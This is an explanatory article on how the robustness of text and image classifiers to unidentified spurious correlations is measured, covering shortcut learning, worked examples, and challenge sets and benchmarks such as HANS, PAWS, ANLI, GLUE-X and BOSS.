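# Robustness of text and image classifiers to unidentified spurious correlations: how it is measured and what the scores show

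## What is an uncharacterised spurious correlation, and why can the training data not reveal it?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. For example, it may sort film reviews into positive and negative, or name the animal in a photograph. Developers usually collect examples labelled with the correct class and train a model on them, adjusting its parameters until its outputs match the labels, rather than writing the sorting rule by hand.

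The ordinary training procedure is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It needs a loss function ℓ, which returns a larger number the further the model's output lies from the correct label. Given n training examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), ERM searches for the parameters θ with the smallest average loss:

(1/n) · [ℓ(θ; x₁, y₁) + … + ℓ(θ; xₙ, yₙ)]

The formula has no term for how the model arrives at its answer. Any property of the input that lowers the average loss can become part of the model's decision rule, even if it is unrelated to the task.

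Developers usually test a trained model by measuring its accuracy on a random part of the collected examples that they held back from training. These examples are in-distribution (ID) data. They come from the same distribution as the training data, so the same regularities hold in both, apart from chance differences. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different distribution, but the task is the same, as when a model trained on scans from one hospital is used on scans from another. Accuracy is often lower on OOD data, sometimes much lower.

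Research on this drop has focused on four tasks. In natural language inference (NLI), the classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In sentiment classification, it decides whether a text, such as a product review, expresses a positive or a negative opinion. In paraphrase identification, it decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. In object classification, it names the main object in an image.

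### Core features, spurious correlations and shortcuts

A core feature is linked to the label as part of the task, and the link holds across distributions. A cow's shape is a core feature for the label "cow". A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but can weaken or reverse elsewhere. For example, most photographed cows stand on grass, so grass predicts "cow" in most photographs, but it doesn't help identify a cow on a beach. A shortcut is a learned decision rule that uses a spurious correlation.

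The standard example in text comes from NLI. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) examined two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, whose makers had paid crowd workers to write the hypotheses. For each premise, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true. A quick way to write the last kind is to insert a negation, and words such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong indicators of contradiction. The researchers then trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, it could not judge how the two sentences relate, yet it chose the right label for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI, where always guessing the most common class gives about 35%.

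*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reports counts that show how strong the negation cue is. Contradictions make up a third of all MultiNLI training pairs, but 76% of those with a negation word in the hypothesis. Only about 7% of training pairs have such a word, so negation accounts for a small part of the hypothesis-only classifier's performance. The rest came from various weaker cues. In SNLI, for instance, neutral hypotheses tend to be long, and entailed ones contain generic words like "animal" and "outdoors".

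In images, the background can be the spurious cue, as the negation word is in text. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that fail to recognise a cow on a beach and that label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. To study this effect in a controlled setting, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by placing photographed birds on separate photographs of land or water. In its training set, 98.4% of the birds on land backgrounds are landbirds and 85.2% of those on water are waterbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

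A model trained on Waterbirds with empirical risk minimisation (ERM) reached 97.3% average accuracy on in-distribution test data, but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. For MultiNLI, with six combinations of label and negation, the figures were 82.5% and 65.7%. Both models classified at least 99.9% of the training examples in the worst combination correctly. They had fitted the training examples that broke the correlation, but had not learned a rule that worked on new ones.

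### Known and uncharacterised correlations

Sagawa and colleagues could compute the 60.0% because they knew which feature was spurious. Each Waterbirds image has a group label that records its class and the value of its spurious feature, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Group labels also help in training. The researchers minimised the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss, stopped training early, and raised worst-group accuracy to 86.0% on Waterbirds and 77.7% on MultiNLI.

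A correlation is uncharacterised when nobody has named it, labelled it or described it to the training method. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia well in X-ray scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly in scans from new ones. The model could identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for example from a metal token that appears on the scan. By combining this with the rate of pneumonia at each hospital, it could predict pneumonia fairly well while using little information about the lungs. The developers' data did not record metal tokens, and they had no reason to add them. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) observe in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* that datasets rarely record such factors, although convolutional networks (the usual networks for images) pick them up easily.

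A correlation is uncharacterised when the training method is not given information that identifies it, so the same correlation can be uncharacterised in one experiment and known in another. Researchers often withhold the group labels of a dataset such as Waterbirds from the training method and use them only to score the result. Nobody could score the pneumonia classifier this way before the token was found, and the available evidence was its accuracy at an unfamiliar hospital.

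### A worked example

A model with two features shows how ERM learns a shortcut and how the resulting scores behave. Suppose the label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A core feature C, also +1 or −1, agrees with the label 80% of the time, and a spurious feature S agrees with it 95% of the time. The two features are independent given the label, so whether one disagrees with the label does not affect whether the other does.

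Observing C = +1 is four times as likely when the label is +1 as when it is −1, because 0.80/0.20 = 4. For S the ratio is 0.95/0.05 = 19. With balanced labels and independent features, the best prediction multiplies these ratios or, equivalently, adds their natural logarithms, ln 4 = 1.39 and ln 19 = 2.94:

log-odds of Y = +1: 1.39 · C + 2.94 · S

The best ID predictor outputs +1 when this sum is positive and −1 when it is negative. Since 2.94 exceeds 1.39, the sum always has the same sign as S. The core feature changes only the predictor's confidence, which is 98.7% when the two features agree and about 83% when they disagree.

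Both features are right in 76% of cases, only S in 19%, only C in 4%, and neither in 1%. Following S therefore gives 95% accuracy and following C gives 80%. A developer who chose the core feature would lose 15 points of accuracy on the ID test set, and more training data would not change this. Alavi (2026) proves in *Peel, Don't Whack* that, for a model of this form with any number of spurious features, logistic regression on unlimited data converges to exactly these log-odds weights when the features have unit size.

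Now let the reliability of S change in the test data while everything else stays fixed.

| How often S agrees with the label in the test data | Accuracy of the shortcut model | Accuracy of the core rule |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (ID) | 95% | 80% |
| 90% | 90% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 5% | 5% | 80% |

On the mild shift, the shortcut model scores ten points higher and so appears more robust than the other model. It keeps its lead until the reliability of S drops below 80%. It performs at chance when the correlation disappears, and is wrong 19 times out of 20 when the correlation reverses. The model is the same in every row. An evaluator with only the 90% test set would rank the two models in the opposite order from an evaluator with only the 50% set, and neither score alone would show which feature a model uses.

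The accuracy drop from ID to OOD data ranks the two models differently from OOD accuracy. On the mild shift, the shortcut model loses five points and the core rule loses none, but the shortcut model is still more accurate. Which model looks more robust therefore depends on the measure as well as the test set.

Experiments on real networks show the same pattern. Colored MNIST consists of images of handwritten digits in red or green, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random so that the digit's shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. In training, colour predicts the label better than shape does. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that the baseline methods stayed accurate on test data where colour correlated with the label in the same direction as in training, at strengths of 90% and 80%,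 but did badly when the direction was reversed. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that ERM and the other standard methods scored at most 10.5% with colour reversed, although 75% was attainable using shape.

Many widely used test sets may resemble the 90% row. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) audited leading OOD datasets in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* and concluded that in most of them, the spurious correlation does not shift in a way that would harm a model relying on it. That would explain why plain ERM so often achieves the highest OOD accuracy.

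### Why the training data cannot settle which feature is stable

The worked example assumed that C was the core feature. If instead the feature with 95% reliability defined the task, and the one with 80% reliability were an accident of data collection, ERM's rule would be correct, even though every frequency in the training data would be the same.

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves this observation. Its training data is pooled from two environments, which are parts of the data where spurious correlations have different strengths, such as two hospitals. There is no record of which environment each example came from. Two binary features, X₁ and X₂, agree with the label at the following rates under two competing explanations of how the data arose.

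| Account | Feature | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: X₁ is stable | X₁ | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| A: X₁ is stable | X₂ | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| B: X₂ is stable | X₁ | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| B: X₂ is stable | X₂ | 85% | 85% | 85% |

In account A, X₁ causes the label and the label causes X₂. In account B, X₂ causes the label and the label causes X₁. The pooled data are identical under both accounts: both features agree with the label in 63.75% of cases, only X₁ in 11.25%, only X₂ in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. Suppose that in a third environment the unstable feature, which is X₂ in account A and X₁ in account B, agrees with the label only 10% of the time. A rule that follows X₂ then scores 10% under account A and 85% under account B, while a rule that follows X₁ scores 75% under A and 10% under B. A learner trained only on the pooled inputs and labels must produce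 the same model in both cases, so it cannot follow the stable feature in both.

The two-feature case is an instance of a general theorem. Lin and colleagues show that whenever the spurious features in pooled data carry information about the label, another causal model exists that generates the same distribution but has different stable features, including some that are spurious in the first model. The theorem concerns the whole distribution, not a finite sample, so collecting more examples of the same kind does not help. An ID test set does not help either, because it comes from the same distribution. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of stars and moons in which the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left. A classifier can pass the ID test by using shape, location or the number of white pixels. A simple fully connected network learned the location rule, and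 its accuracy dropped to chance when the shapes moved.

Lin and colleagues also tested this on trained networks. They used Colored MNIST, where shape is the stable feature and colour is spurious, and built a second dataset, MCOLOR, with the roles reversed. ERM scored 14.5% on the shifted test set of Colored MNIST and 80.1% on that of MCOLOR, because it relies on the more predictive feature, which is stable only in MCOLOR. EIIL, which infers the environments from the behaviour of an ERM model, scored 67.2% on Colored MNIST and 17.8% on MCOLOR. The Colored MNIST results alone would suggest that EIIL solves the problem.

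The theorem rules out a guarantee from input-label pairs alone. It leaves room for methods that use something more, and the something more comes in several kinds:

- *Environments.* If each example carries a record of its source, a learner can look for the feature whose link to the label stays constant across sources. Invariant risk minimisation, which had this record, scored 66.4% on Colored MNIST and 84.7% on MCOLOR. Lin and colleagues show that cheaper side information, such as the time or place of recording, can sometimes stand in for it.
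- *Edits.* A person or a program can change a suspected feature, for instance by swapping the background of a photograph, while the label stays the same. The claim that the label stays the same is the extra information.
- *Assumptions about what a model learns first.* Some methods treat the mistakes of an ordinary or briefly trained model as a sign of where a shortcut fails. They assume that such a model relies mainly on the spurious feature. EIIL makes this assumption, which holds in Colored MNIST and fails in MCOLOR.

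The design of a network can carry an assumption too. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have used the location of the stars and moons, because it treats a shape the same wherever it appears in the image. Common knowledge can also supply an assumption, since people don't need a second dataset to know that grass is not part of a cow. But such knowledge covers only correlations people have thought of, and an uncharacterised correlation is one they have not described.

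### Why training produces shortcuts even when the core feature suffices

In the worked example, the core feature is wrong a fifth of the time, so the spurious feature adds information about the label and ERM can lower its training loss by using it. This cannot fully explain why networks use spurious features, because they use grass to recognise cows even though a cow's shape identifies it almost perfectly. Another common explanation is that spurious features are simpler to learn than core ones. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, ruled out both explanations by studying tasks where the core features determine the label completely, a simple linear rule on them is enough, and the spurious feature is only partly predictive. ERM still relied on the spurious feature, and they traced this to two properties of the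 training data.

Their analysis concerns linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the products to get a score, and answer according to the score's sign. When many such classifiers fit the training data perfectly, gradient descent (the step-by-step procedure that reduces the loss) approaches the max-margin classifier if it runs forever. Among the classifiers that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side, this is the one whose weights have the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of their squares).

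*Geometric skew* arises because larger datasets need larger weights. In experiments on images of handwritten digits, the norm of the max-margin classifier grew with the number of training examples, perhaps because more data bring in rarer and harder cases. Suppose the images also have a background that matches the label in a large majority of examples but not in a small minority. A classifier that uses only core features must fit all the examples with them, which requires a norm of ‖w_all‖. A classifier that also puts some weight on the background can use it to fit the majority, and needs the core features only to fit the minority. Its norm is slightly more than ‖w_min‖, which is far smaller than ‖w_all‖ because the minority has few examples. The second classifier therefore has the smaller norm, so it is the max-margin solution.

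For a background feature with values +1 and −1, the researchers prove that its weight is at least

1 − 2 · √(‖w_min‖ / ‖w_all‖)

If the ratio of the norms is 0.01, the weight on the background is at least 0.8. Reversing the background then lowers an example's score by at least 1.6, so an example that scored 1 now scores −0.6 or lower and is misclassified. As the correlation weakens, the minority grows, the two norms get closer, and a matching upper bound forces the weight towards zero.

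*Statistical skew* comes from stopping gradient descent after a finite time. The simplest example is a dataset with one core feature that always equals the label and one spurious feature that equals it with probability p. This dataset has no geometric skew, and the max-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature however large p is, but gradient descent takes a long time to reach that classifier. At the start every example has about the same loss, so the first step moves each weight in proportion to the average product of feature and label. For the spurious feature that average is 2p − 1, which is zero at p = 0.5 and 0.9 at p = 0.95. Later steps correct this early reliance on the spurious feature, but slowly, because the gradients shrink as the loss falls. The influence of the spurious feature relative to the core one declines only as 1/ln t, where t is the training time, and it starts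 from a higher level when p is larger. Halving it therefore requires roughly squaring the training time.

To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of images. The spurious feature matched the label in one copy and opposed it in the other, so across the two copies it carried no information about the label. They then repeated the matching copy until it outnumbered the other ten to one. Repeating images does not change the geometry of the dataset, so any added reliance on the feature had to come from the statistical skew. Networks trained on the skewed set were less robust to changes in the feature than those trained on the balanced set, on digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

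The proofs cover linear models on deliberately easy tasks, and the researchers stress that real networks fail in further ways. One of their experiments shows how hard a correlation can be to spot. They tinted most images in a set of cats and dogs slightly blue and the rest slightly green, with no link between tint and animal. When they tinted all the test images green, accuracy fell by at least 20 points. They attributed the fall to a correlation, invisible to a person looking through the pictures, between the label and one component of the difference between two colour channels.

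### What "spurious" means

Statisticians call a correlation spurious when neither variable causes the other and the link comes from chance or a third factor. Machine learning researchers mostly use the word differently. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed 287 papers and found that 12 (4%) relied on a causal definition. In 44% of the papers, researchers called a correlation spurious because it fails to generalise to new data, in 36% because it is irrelevant to the task, in 28% because it does social or ethical harm, and in 18% because a human would not use it. A paper could give more than one of these reasons.

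A correlation can be spurious on the causal reading but not on the generalisation reading. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so tidal range predicts brightness without causing it. Bell and Wang point out that this correlation, spurious in the statistician's sense, is stable and could be useful for forecasting. They object to the generalisation reading because researchers seldom specify the distributions to which a correlation ought to generalise. No correlation holds under every conceivable change, so without a list of relevant changes, every correlation counts as spurious. Similarly, S in the worked example does harm if its reliability can fall below 80% and helps otherwise.

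*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) offers a partial reconciliation by arguing that correlations without a causal basis are the most likely to change from one setting to another, because shifts tend to alter how often things occur together but not what words mean. If the reviewers in a dataset happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "delicious" predict a positive review. It is easy to imagine other reviewers who dislike pizza, but hard to imagine any who would use "delicious" as a complaint.

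Spurious correlations are harder to define in language because the effect of almost every word depends on its context. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) conclude that in language understanding, all simple correlations between single input features and labels are spurious, and that a good dataset would contain none. By that standard, "delicious" is as suspect as "pizza" as a predictor of sentiment. Eisenstein replies that the standard is too broad, because ordinary text almost never satisfies it, even when collected without bias. He also considers it too narrow, because a word can affect the label without predicting it on its own. For example, if negated and plain phrasings are equally common in positive and negative reviews, neither "not" nor the adjective predicts the sentiment by itself, although changing either one reverses it. He concludes that no useful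 definition of spuriousness is possible without knowledge of the domain.

The word "not" is the textbook example of a spurious feature in NLI, and also the hardest case. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, sort features by two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature did. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label in an example that lacked both. A director's name in a film review has low values for both, and a good model should ignore it. Negation has low sufficiency but high necessity. For example, the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts the premise that a differential compounds to a hefty sum over time, but a reader who can't see the "not" can no longer determine the label.

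The link between negation and contradiction behind the 76% figure for MultiNLI therefore comes partly from the habits of crowd workers and partly from what negation means. The first part may vanish in text from another source. Swapping the director's name and checking that the output doesn't change is a fair test of robustness, but the same test applied to "not" would penalise a model for correctly responding to a change in meaning. The distinction also matters for training. Joshi and colleagues found that removing a spurious feature from a model's internal representation works when the feature is irrelevant, but removing a necessary one considerably lowers task performance.

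## How is robustness measured in natural language inference, sentiment and paraphrase tasks?

Researchers test text classifiers for shortcuts in two main ways. One is to write a challenge set, a test set where one suspected shortcut gives wrong answers. The other is to measure how much accuracy the model loses on someone else's dataset for the same task, such as tweets for a model trained on product reviews. Researchers have to guess what the model has learned to write a challenge set. They can use another dataset without guessing, but they can't tell from a low score what caused it.

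### HANS, a challenge set for word overlap

The best-known challenge set for NLI is HANS, introduced by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They suspected that models trained on MultiNLI (also called MNLI) judge two sentences by the words they share. They found 2,158 training pairs labelled entailment in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, and only 261 with the same overlap and another label. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could label them correctly by learning a second shortcut about negation and keeping the first.

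HANS tests three versions of this suspicion. In each example below, the rule wrongly predicts entailment.

| Heuristic | Rule | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
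| Constituent | A premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all, using vocabulary that kept the sentences plausible. Where the answer depends on the grammar of a verb, they used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MultiNLI in the relevant constructions, so that unfamiliar verbs could not explain a failure.

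MultiNLI has three labels, but HANS has only two, entailment and non-entailment, because contradiction and neutral are hard to tell apart in its sentence pairs. For example, if the premise says that a judge helped an actor, the actor may also have helped the judge, so the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge" could be neutral. But the premise suggests that the actor did not help the judge, which would make the hypothesis a contradiction. To score a model trained on MultiNLI, the evaluator takes the model's highest-scoring label and counts both contradiction and neutral as non-entailment.

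Half of the HANS pairs are entailments, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%, the same as random guessing. The overall score can be misleading because a model could score 60% by getting 60% of each half right, or by getting all of the entailments and 20% of the other pairs right. The second result would indicate heavy use of the heuristics.

McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MultiNLI and reported accuracy separately for the two halves of HANS. All four models were almost always right on the entailment half, but in most cases scored below 10% on the non-entailment half. One of them was BERT, which was pretrained on a large body of text and then fine-tuned (trained further) on MultiNLI's labelled pairs. BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI itself, but 0% on HANS pairs in which the hypothesis swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The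 lawyer called the judge". Crowd workers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS, and linguists averaged 97%. The crowd workers were about equally accurate on both halves, so the heuristics probably did not cause their mistakes.

A high score on HANS is harder to interpret if the model has trained on similar sentences. BERT did very well on HANS after McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built from the same templates to its training data. When they left some sentence types out of the added pairs, BERT scored 0% on the omitted pairs in which a passive premise entails the hypothesis. The added data still contained many passive premises that did not entail their hypotheses, and the researchers suggest that BERT had learned to predict non-entailment for every passive premise.

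### Hard subsets and adversarially written pairs

Researchers can test for a shortcut without writing new sentences by scoring models on a hard subset of an existing test set. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI and MultiNLI test sets into "easy" pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" pairs, which it got wrong. The best of the three full NLI models they tested scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. In each case, both subsets come from the same dataset, so a change of source cannot explain the gap.

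However, selecting a hard subset can reverse the correlation between a cue and a label instead of removing it. If one removes every contradiction that contains "no", the remaining pairs with that word are mostly neutral or entailed. Gururangan and colleagues warn that the word then becomes a new artifact, one that is evidence against contradiction.

The hard subset also depends on the classifier used to define it. In *How Hard is this Test Set?*, Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues (2024) gave only the SNLI hypotheses to RoBERTa, a stronger successor of BERT. It reached 71.7% accuracy, compared with 67% for the word-counting classifier. The original hard subset may therefore still contain cues that a stronger model can use.

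Cosma and colleagues built harder subsets by training RoBERTa on the test set, once with the premises and once without. They recorded how confidently and consistently the model learned each correct label, then used these measurements to cluster the pairs into three levels of difficulty. A RoBERTa model trained on the usual training set scored 56% on the hardest SNLI pairs and 53% on the hardest MultiNLI pairs, compared with 92% and 88% on the complete test sets. These scores are low partly because the clustering used a similar model's confidence in the correct answer. RoBERTa also scored only 29% on the hardest group in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset where the hypothesis alone reveals little about the label. Cosma and colleagues interpret the FEVER groups as levels of difficulty, not necessarily as a sign of annotation artifacts.

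For *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI), Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave human writers a premise and a target label, and asked for a hypothesis that a current model would misclassify. The writers saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. For example, one premise defined melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons. The writer's hypothesis was that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat, and the model wrongly predicted entailment. The test set includes only pairs that the model misclassified and whose labels other people confirmed.

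Adversarial NLI collected examples in three rounds, training a stronger model before each new round. In the first round, writers tried to fool a BERT model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. The round's test set contains only examples that model got wrong, so its score there is 0%. A RoBERTa model with the same training data scored 47.6%, 25.4% and 22.1% on the three rounds, where chance is 33%. After training on all three rounds and other NLI data, RoBERTa scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4%.

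ANLI's test leaves out the pairs that failed to fool the model, so a score below chance does not mean that guessing would work better in ordinary use. The scores also depend on which model the writers worked against. On the same round, BERT scored 0% and RoBERTa 47.6%. ANLI's premises are also much longer than SNLI's and mostly come from Wikipedia. ANLI shows that people can find a model's weaknesses, but a single score does not identify those weaknesses or show whether the errors come from shortcuts or difficult reasoning.

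### PAWS, a challenge set for paraphrase

Paraphrase identification models are usually trained on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), about 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora. Only about 1,000 of these pairs use exactly the same words in a different order, and 80% of those are paraphrases. A model can therefore do well by treating shared words as a sign of shared meaning.

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) introduced a challenge set to test for this shortcut. A program swapped words or phrases of the same type within a sentence and kept the results that a language model rated natural. One pair is "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" Five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept those on which at least four agreed. BERT trained on QQP scored 90.5% on the QQP test set and 33.5% on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions.

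Unlike HANS, the set is unbalanced, and only about 31% of its pairs are paraphrases. A model that always answers "paraphrase" would therefore score about 31%, and one that always answers "not a paraphrase" would score about 69%. BERT's 33.5% is close to the score for always answering "paraphrase", which fits the suspected shortcut. But a training method could double BERT's score just by making the model answer "paraphrase" less often.

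Zhang and colleagues therefore also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the model ranks paraphrases above other pairs and does not depend on a cut-off. BERT scored 35.1, barely better than the score of about 31 expected from a random ranking. With about 12,000 PAWS pairs added to its training data, it reached 85.0% accuracy and a ranking score of 83.1, without any loss on QQP. A simple model based on words and adjacent word pairs gained only one point of accuracy from the same data, as expected if the task depends on sentence structure.

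### Sentiment across sources

For sentiment, researchers more often test on datasets from different sources than the training data. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained T5-large, a pretrained language model, to classify Amazon product reviews as positive, negative or neutral, then tested it on six other datasets.

| Test set | Kind of text | Average length (words) | Classes in the original data | Accuracy |
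|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (ID) | Product reviews | 55 | 3 | 90.9% |
| DSC | Product reviews | 130 | 2 | 95.6% |
| IMDb | Film reviews | 229 | 2 | 92.7% |
| Yelp | Business reviews | 132 | 3 | 89.3% |
| SST | Sentences from film reviews | 19 | 3 | 75.2% |
| SemEval | Tweets | 20 | 3 | 49.9% |
| DynaSent | Difficult and adversarially written sentences | 14 | 3 | 47.4% |

The model did about as well on long reviews from other sites as on Amazon, and much worse on tweets and single sentences. Subject matter cannot fully explain these differences in score, because IMDb and SST both contain film reviews and their scores differ by more than 17 points. IMDb has longer texts and no neutral class, and either difference could make it easier.

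Moving from Amazon to Twitter changes the topics, the vocabulary, the length and the people who assigned the labels. "Neutral" may also mean something different, since a tweet can state a fact without expressing an opinion. Financial news would be a larger shift of the same kind, where "Costs fell by a tenth" is good news for a company but contains no praise. An accuracy of 49.9% on tweets therefore does not measure how much of the loss comes from a shortcut rather than from these other changes.

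### Minimally revised film reviews

To test sentiment classifiers, an editor reverses the sentiment of a film review with as few changes as possible, for instance by replacing "a gripping two hours" with "a tedious two hours". The film, the actors and most of the wording stay the same. A model that relies only on the unchanged features gives both versions the same label, so it classifies exactly one of them correctly and its accuracy is 50%. Its consistency, the share of reviews for which it classifies every version correctly, is zero.

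This design can expose a shortcut that nobody has named, but only if the editors left the feature the model relies on unchanged when they changed the sentiment.

In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) tested fine-tuned models on two collections of revised film reviews. The best models scored about 95% on the revised reviews, within about two points of their in-distribution accuracy. The researchers also tested Flan-T5, an 11-billion-parameter language model, on revised examples for ten text tasks, and its consistency was low on all of them except film reviews.

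An edited example is a fair test only if its label is correct. Gupta and colleagues examined five programs that automatically edit a text until a classifier changes its answer. The edits are meant to preserve the text's meaning. Using GPT-4 to check the labels, they estimated that for three of the programs, an average of about 40% of the edits to MultiNLI pairs changed the correct label. They put GPT-4's error rate at 10–20%. An evaluator who trusted the original labels would count many correct answers as failures.

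### GLUE-X and BOSS: two ways of choosing shifts

Two benchmark suites combine many of these tests. One, *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), extends GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks. It keeps the training data of eight GLUE tasks and adds 13 OOD test sets, mostly popular public datasets with matching labels. For example, a model trained on sentences from film reviews is tested on reviews from IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and the Indian shopping site Flipkart. A model trained on MultiNLI is tested on the SNLI and SICK datasets and on a part of MultiNLI from other genres. The suite also uses HANS to test models trained on a smaller entailment dataset, so its averages combine results on a challenge set with results on data from new sources.

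The best model in GLUE-X, ELECTRA-large, averaged 89.2% on the original tasks and 74.6% on the new test sets, where human annotators averaged 81.3%. Yang and colleagues concluded that the models fell well short of people, but the gap varied greatly by task. On sentiment, ELECTRA-large scored higher than the annotators, 94.7% to 92.4%. A single test of grammatical acceptability accounts for about 2.6 points of the 6.7-point gap between ELECTRA-large's average and the annotators', and three tasks for which the researchers described the human figures as provisional account for another 3.5.

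Yuan and colleagues criticised GLUE-X for choosing datasets by popularity and without a systematic procedure. Their suite, BOSS, covers five tasks, each with one training dataset and three shifted test sets. For each task, they chose a large and varied training dataset, allowed at most one dataset from each kind of source, and measured the similarity between datasets by comparing the average numerical representations of their texts. IMDb and SST, a common pair in earlier work, had a similarity of 85 out of 100, while Amazon and SST had 34. Among the remaining candidates, they preferred the test sets on which a trained model lost the most accuracy.

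For sentiment, this procedure selected DynaSent, SemEval and SST, the three lowest rows in the table above. For NLI, it selected ANLI, ContractNLI (whose premises are contracts) and WANLI, which the language model GPT-3 generated to imitate difficult patterns in MultiNLI. A fine-tuned T5 model scored 89.4% on MultiNLI, but 36.2% on ANLI, 37.1% on ContractNLI and 63.3% on WANLI. Yuan and colleagues also tried five existing robustness methods. In every task, each method failed to improve on ordinary fine-tuning on at least one dataset.

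BOSS leaves more room for improvement than a collection of similar review datasets. But because the researchers looked for datasets that cause large performance drops, the average drop on BOSS does not estimate how much a model's performance would fall on a typical new source. ANLI and parts of DynaSent add a second selection effect, since their writers were trying to fool a model. The same model trained on Amazon reviews could appear almost perfectly robust or seriously fragile, depending on which sentiment datasets the evaluator chose.

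### Which tests still separate models

Gupta and colleagues asked which of the usual tests were still useful. They collected the training and test pairs from 177 natural language processing papers published between 2020 and 2022, and kept 101 pairs after filtering. They fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters and averaged the results over three random seeds.

On 14 pairs, at least one model scored above 90% on the standard test and lost no more than three points on the shifted one. A T5 model trained on SST-2, the two-class version of SST, scored 96.0% on the SST-2 test set and 97.5% on Yelp. Another T5 model, trained on MultiNLI, scored 91.5% on MultiNLI and 90.2% on SNLI. A new training method might still improve a weaker model on these pairs, but only to the level that another model reaches with ordinary fine-tuning.

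Scores still fell sharply on other tests. For each challenge set, the table gives the best score among models with at least 85% accuracy on their standard test, so different rows may refer to different models.

| Challenge set | Best accuracy | Points below the same model's ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 1 | 66.0% | 26.1 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 53.5% | 38.6 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 49.6% | 42.5 |
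| HANS, lexical overlap | 98.9% | −6.8 (higher than ID) |
| HANS, subsequence | 70.3% | 21.9 |
| HANS, constituent | 71.2% | 21.1 |
| SNLI, hard subset | 85.5% | 6.6 |
| MultiNLI, hard subset | 88.4% | 3.0 |
| PAWS (Quora) | 50.9% | 42.2 |

The best model nearly solved the lexical overlap part of HANS, but no model came close on the other two parts. Passing a test for one shortcut is therefore weak evidence that a model avoids even a closely related one. The 70.3% on subsequences could be an average of very different scores, such as 100% on entailments and about 41% on non-entailments. On PAWS, the best score was below the roughly 69% that a model would get by always answering "not a paraphrase".

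CheckList is a behavioural testing method that checks whether a model has the basic abilities a task requires. It uses simple cases, edits that should leave the answer unchanged and edits that should change it. Gupta and colleagues ran 53 such tests on their paraphrase models. Every model scored above 89% on QQP, but each scored above 95% on fewer than half of the CheckList tests, and on seven tests no model scored above 60%. Larger models generally did better, although the improvement levelled off. Failing such a test shows that a model lacks an ability, but not that it has learned a spurious correlation.

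The training data also affects which tests remain difficult. Gupta and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on WANLI, and it did not show the same large drops in accuracy on HANS or the SNLI hard subset. However, its accuracy on WANLI itself was only 78.3%, so it had less room to fall.

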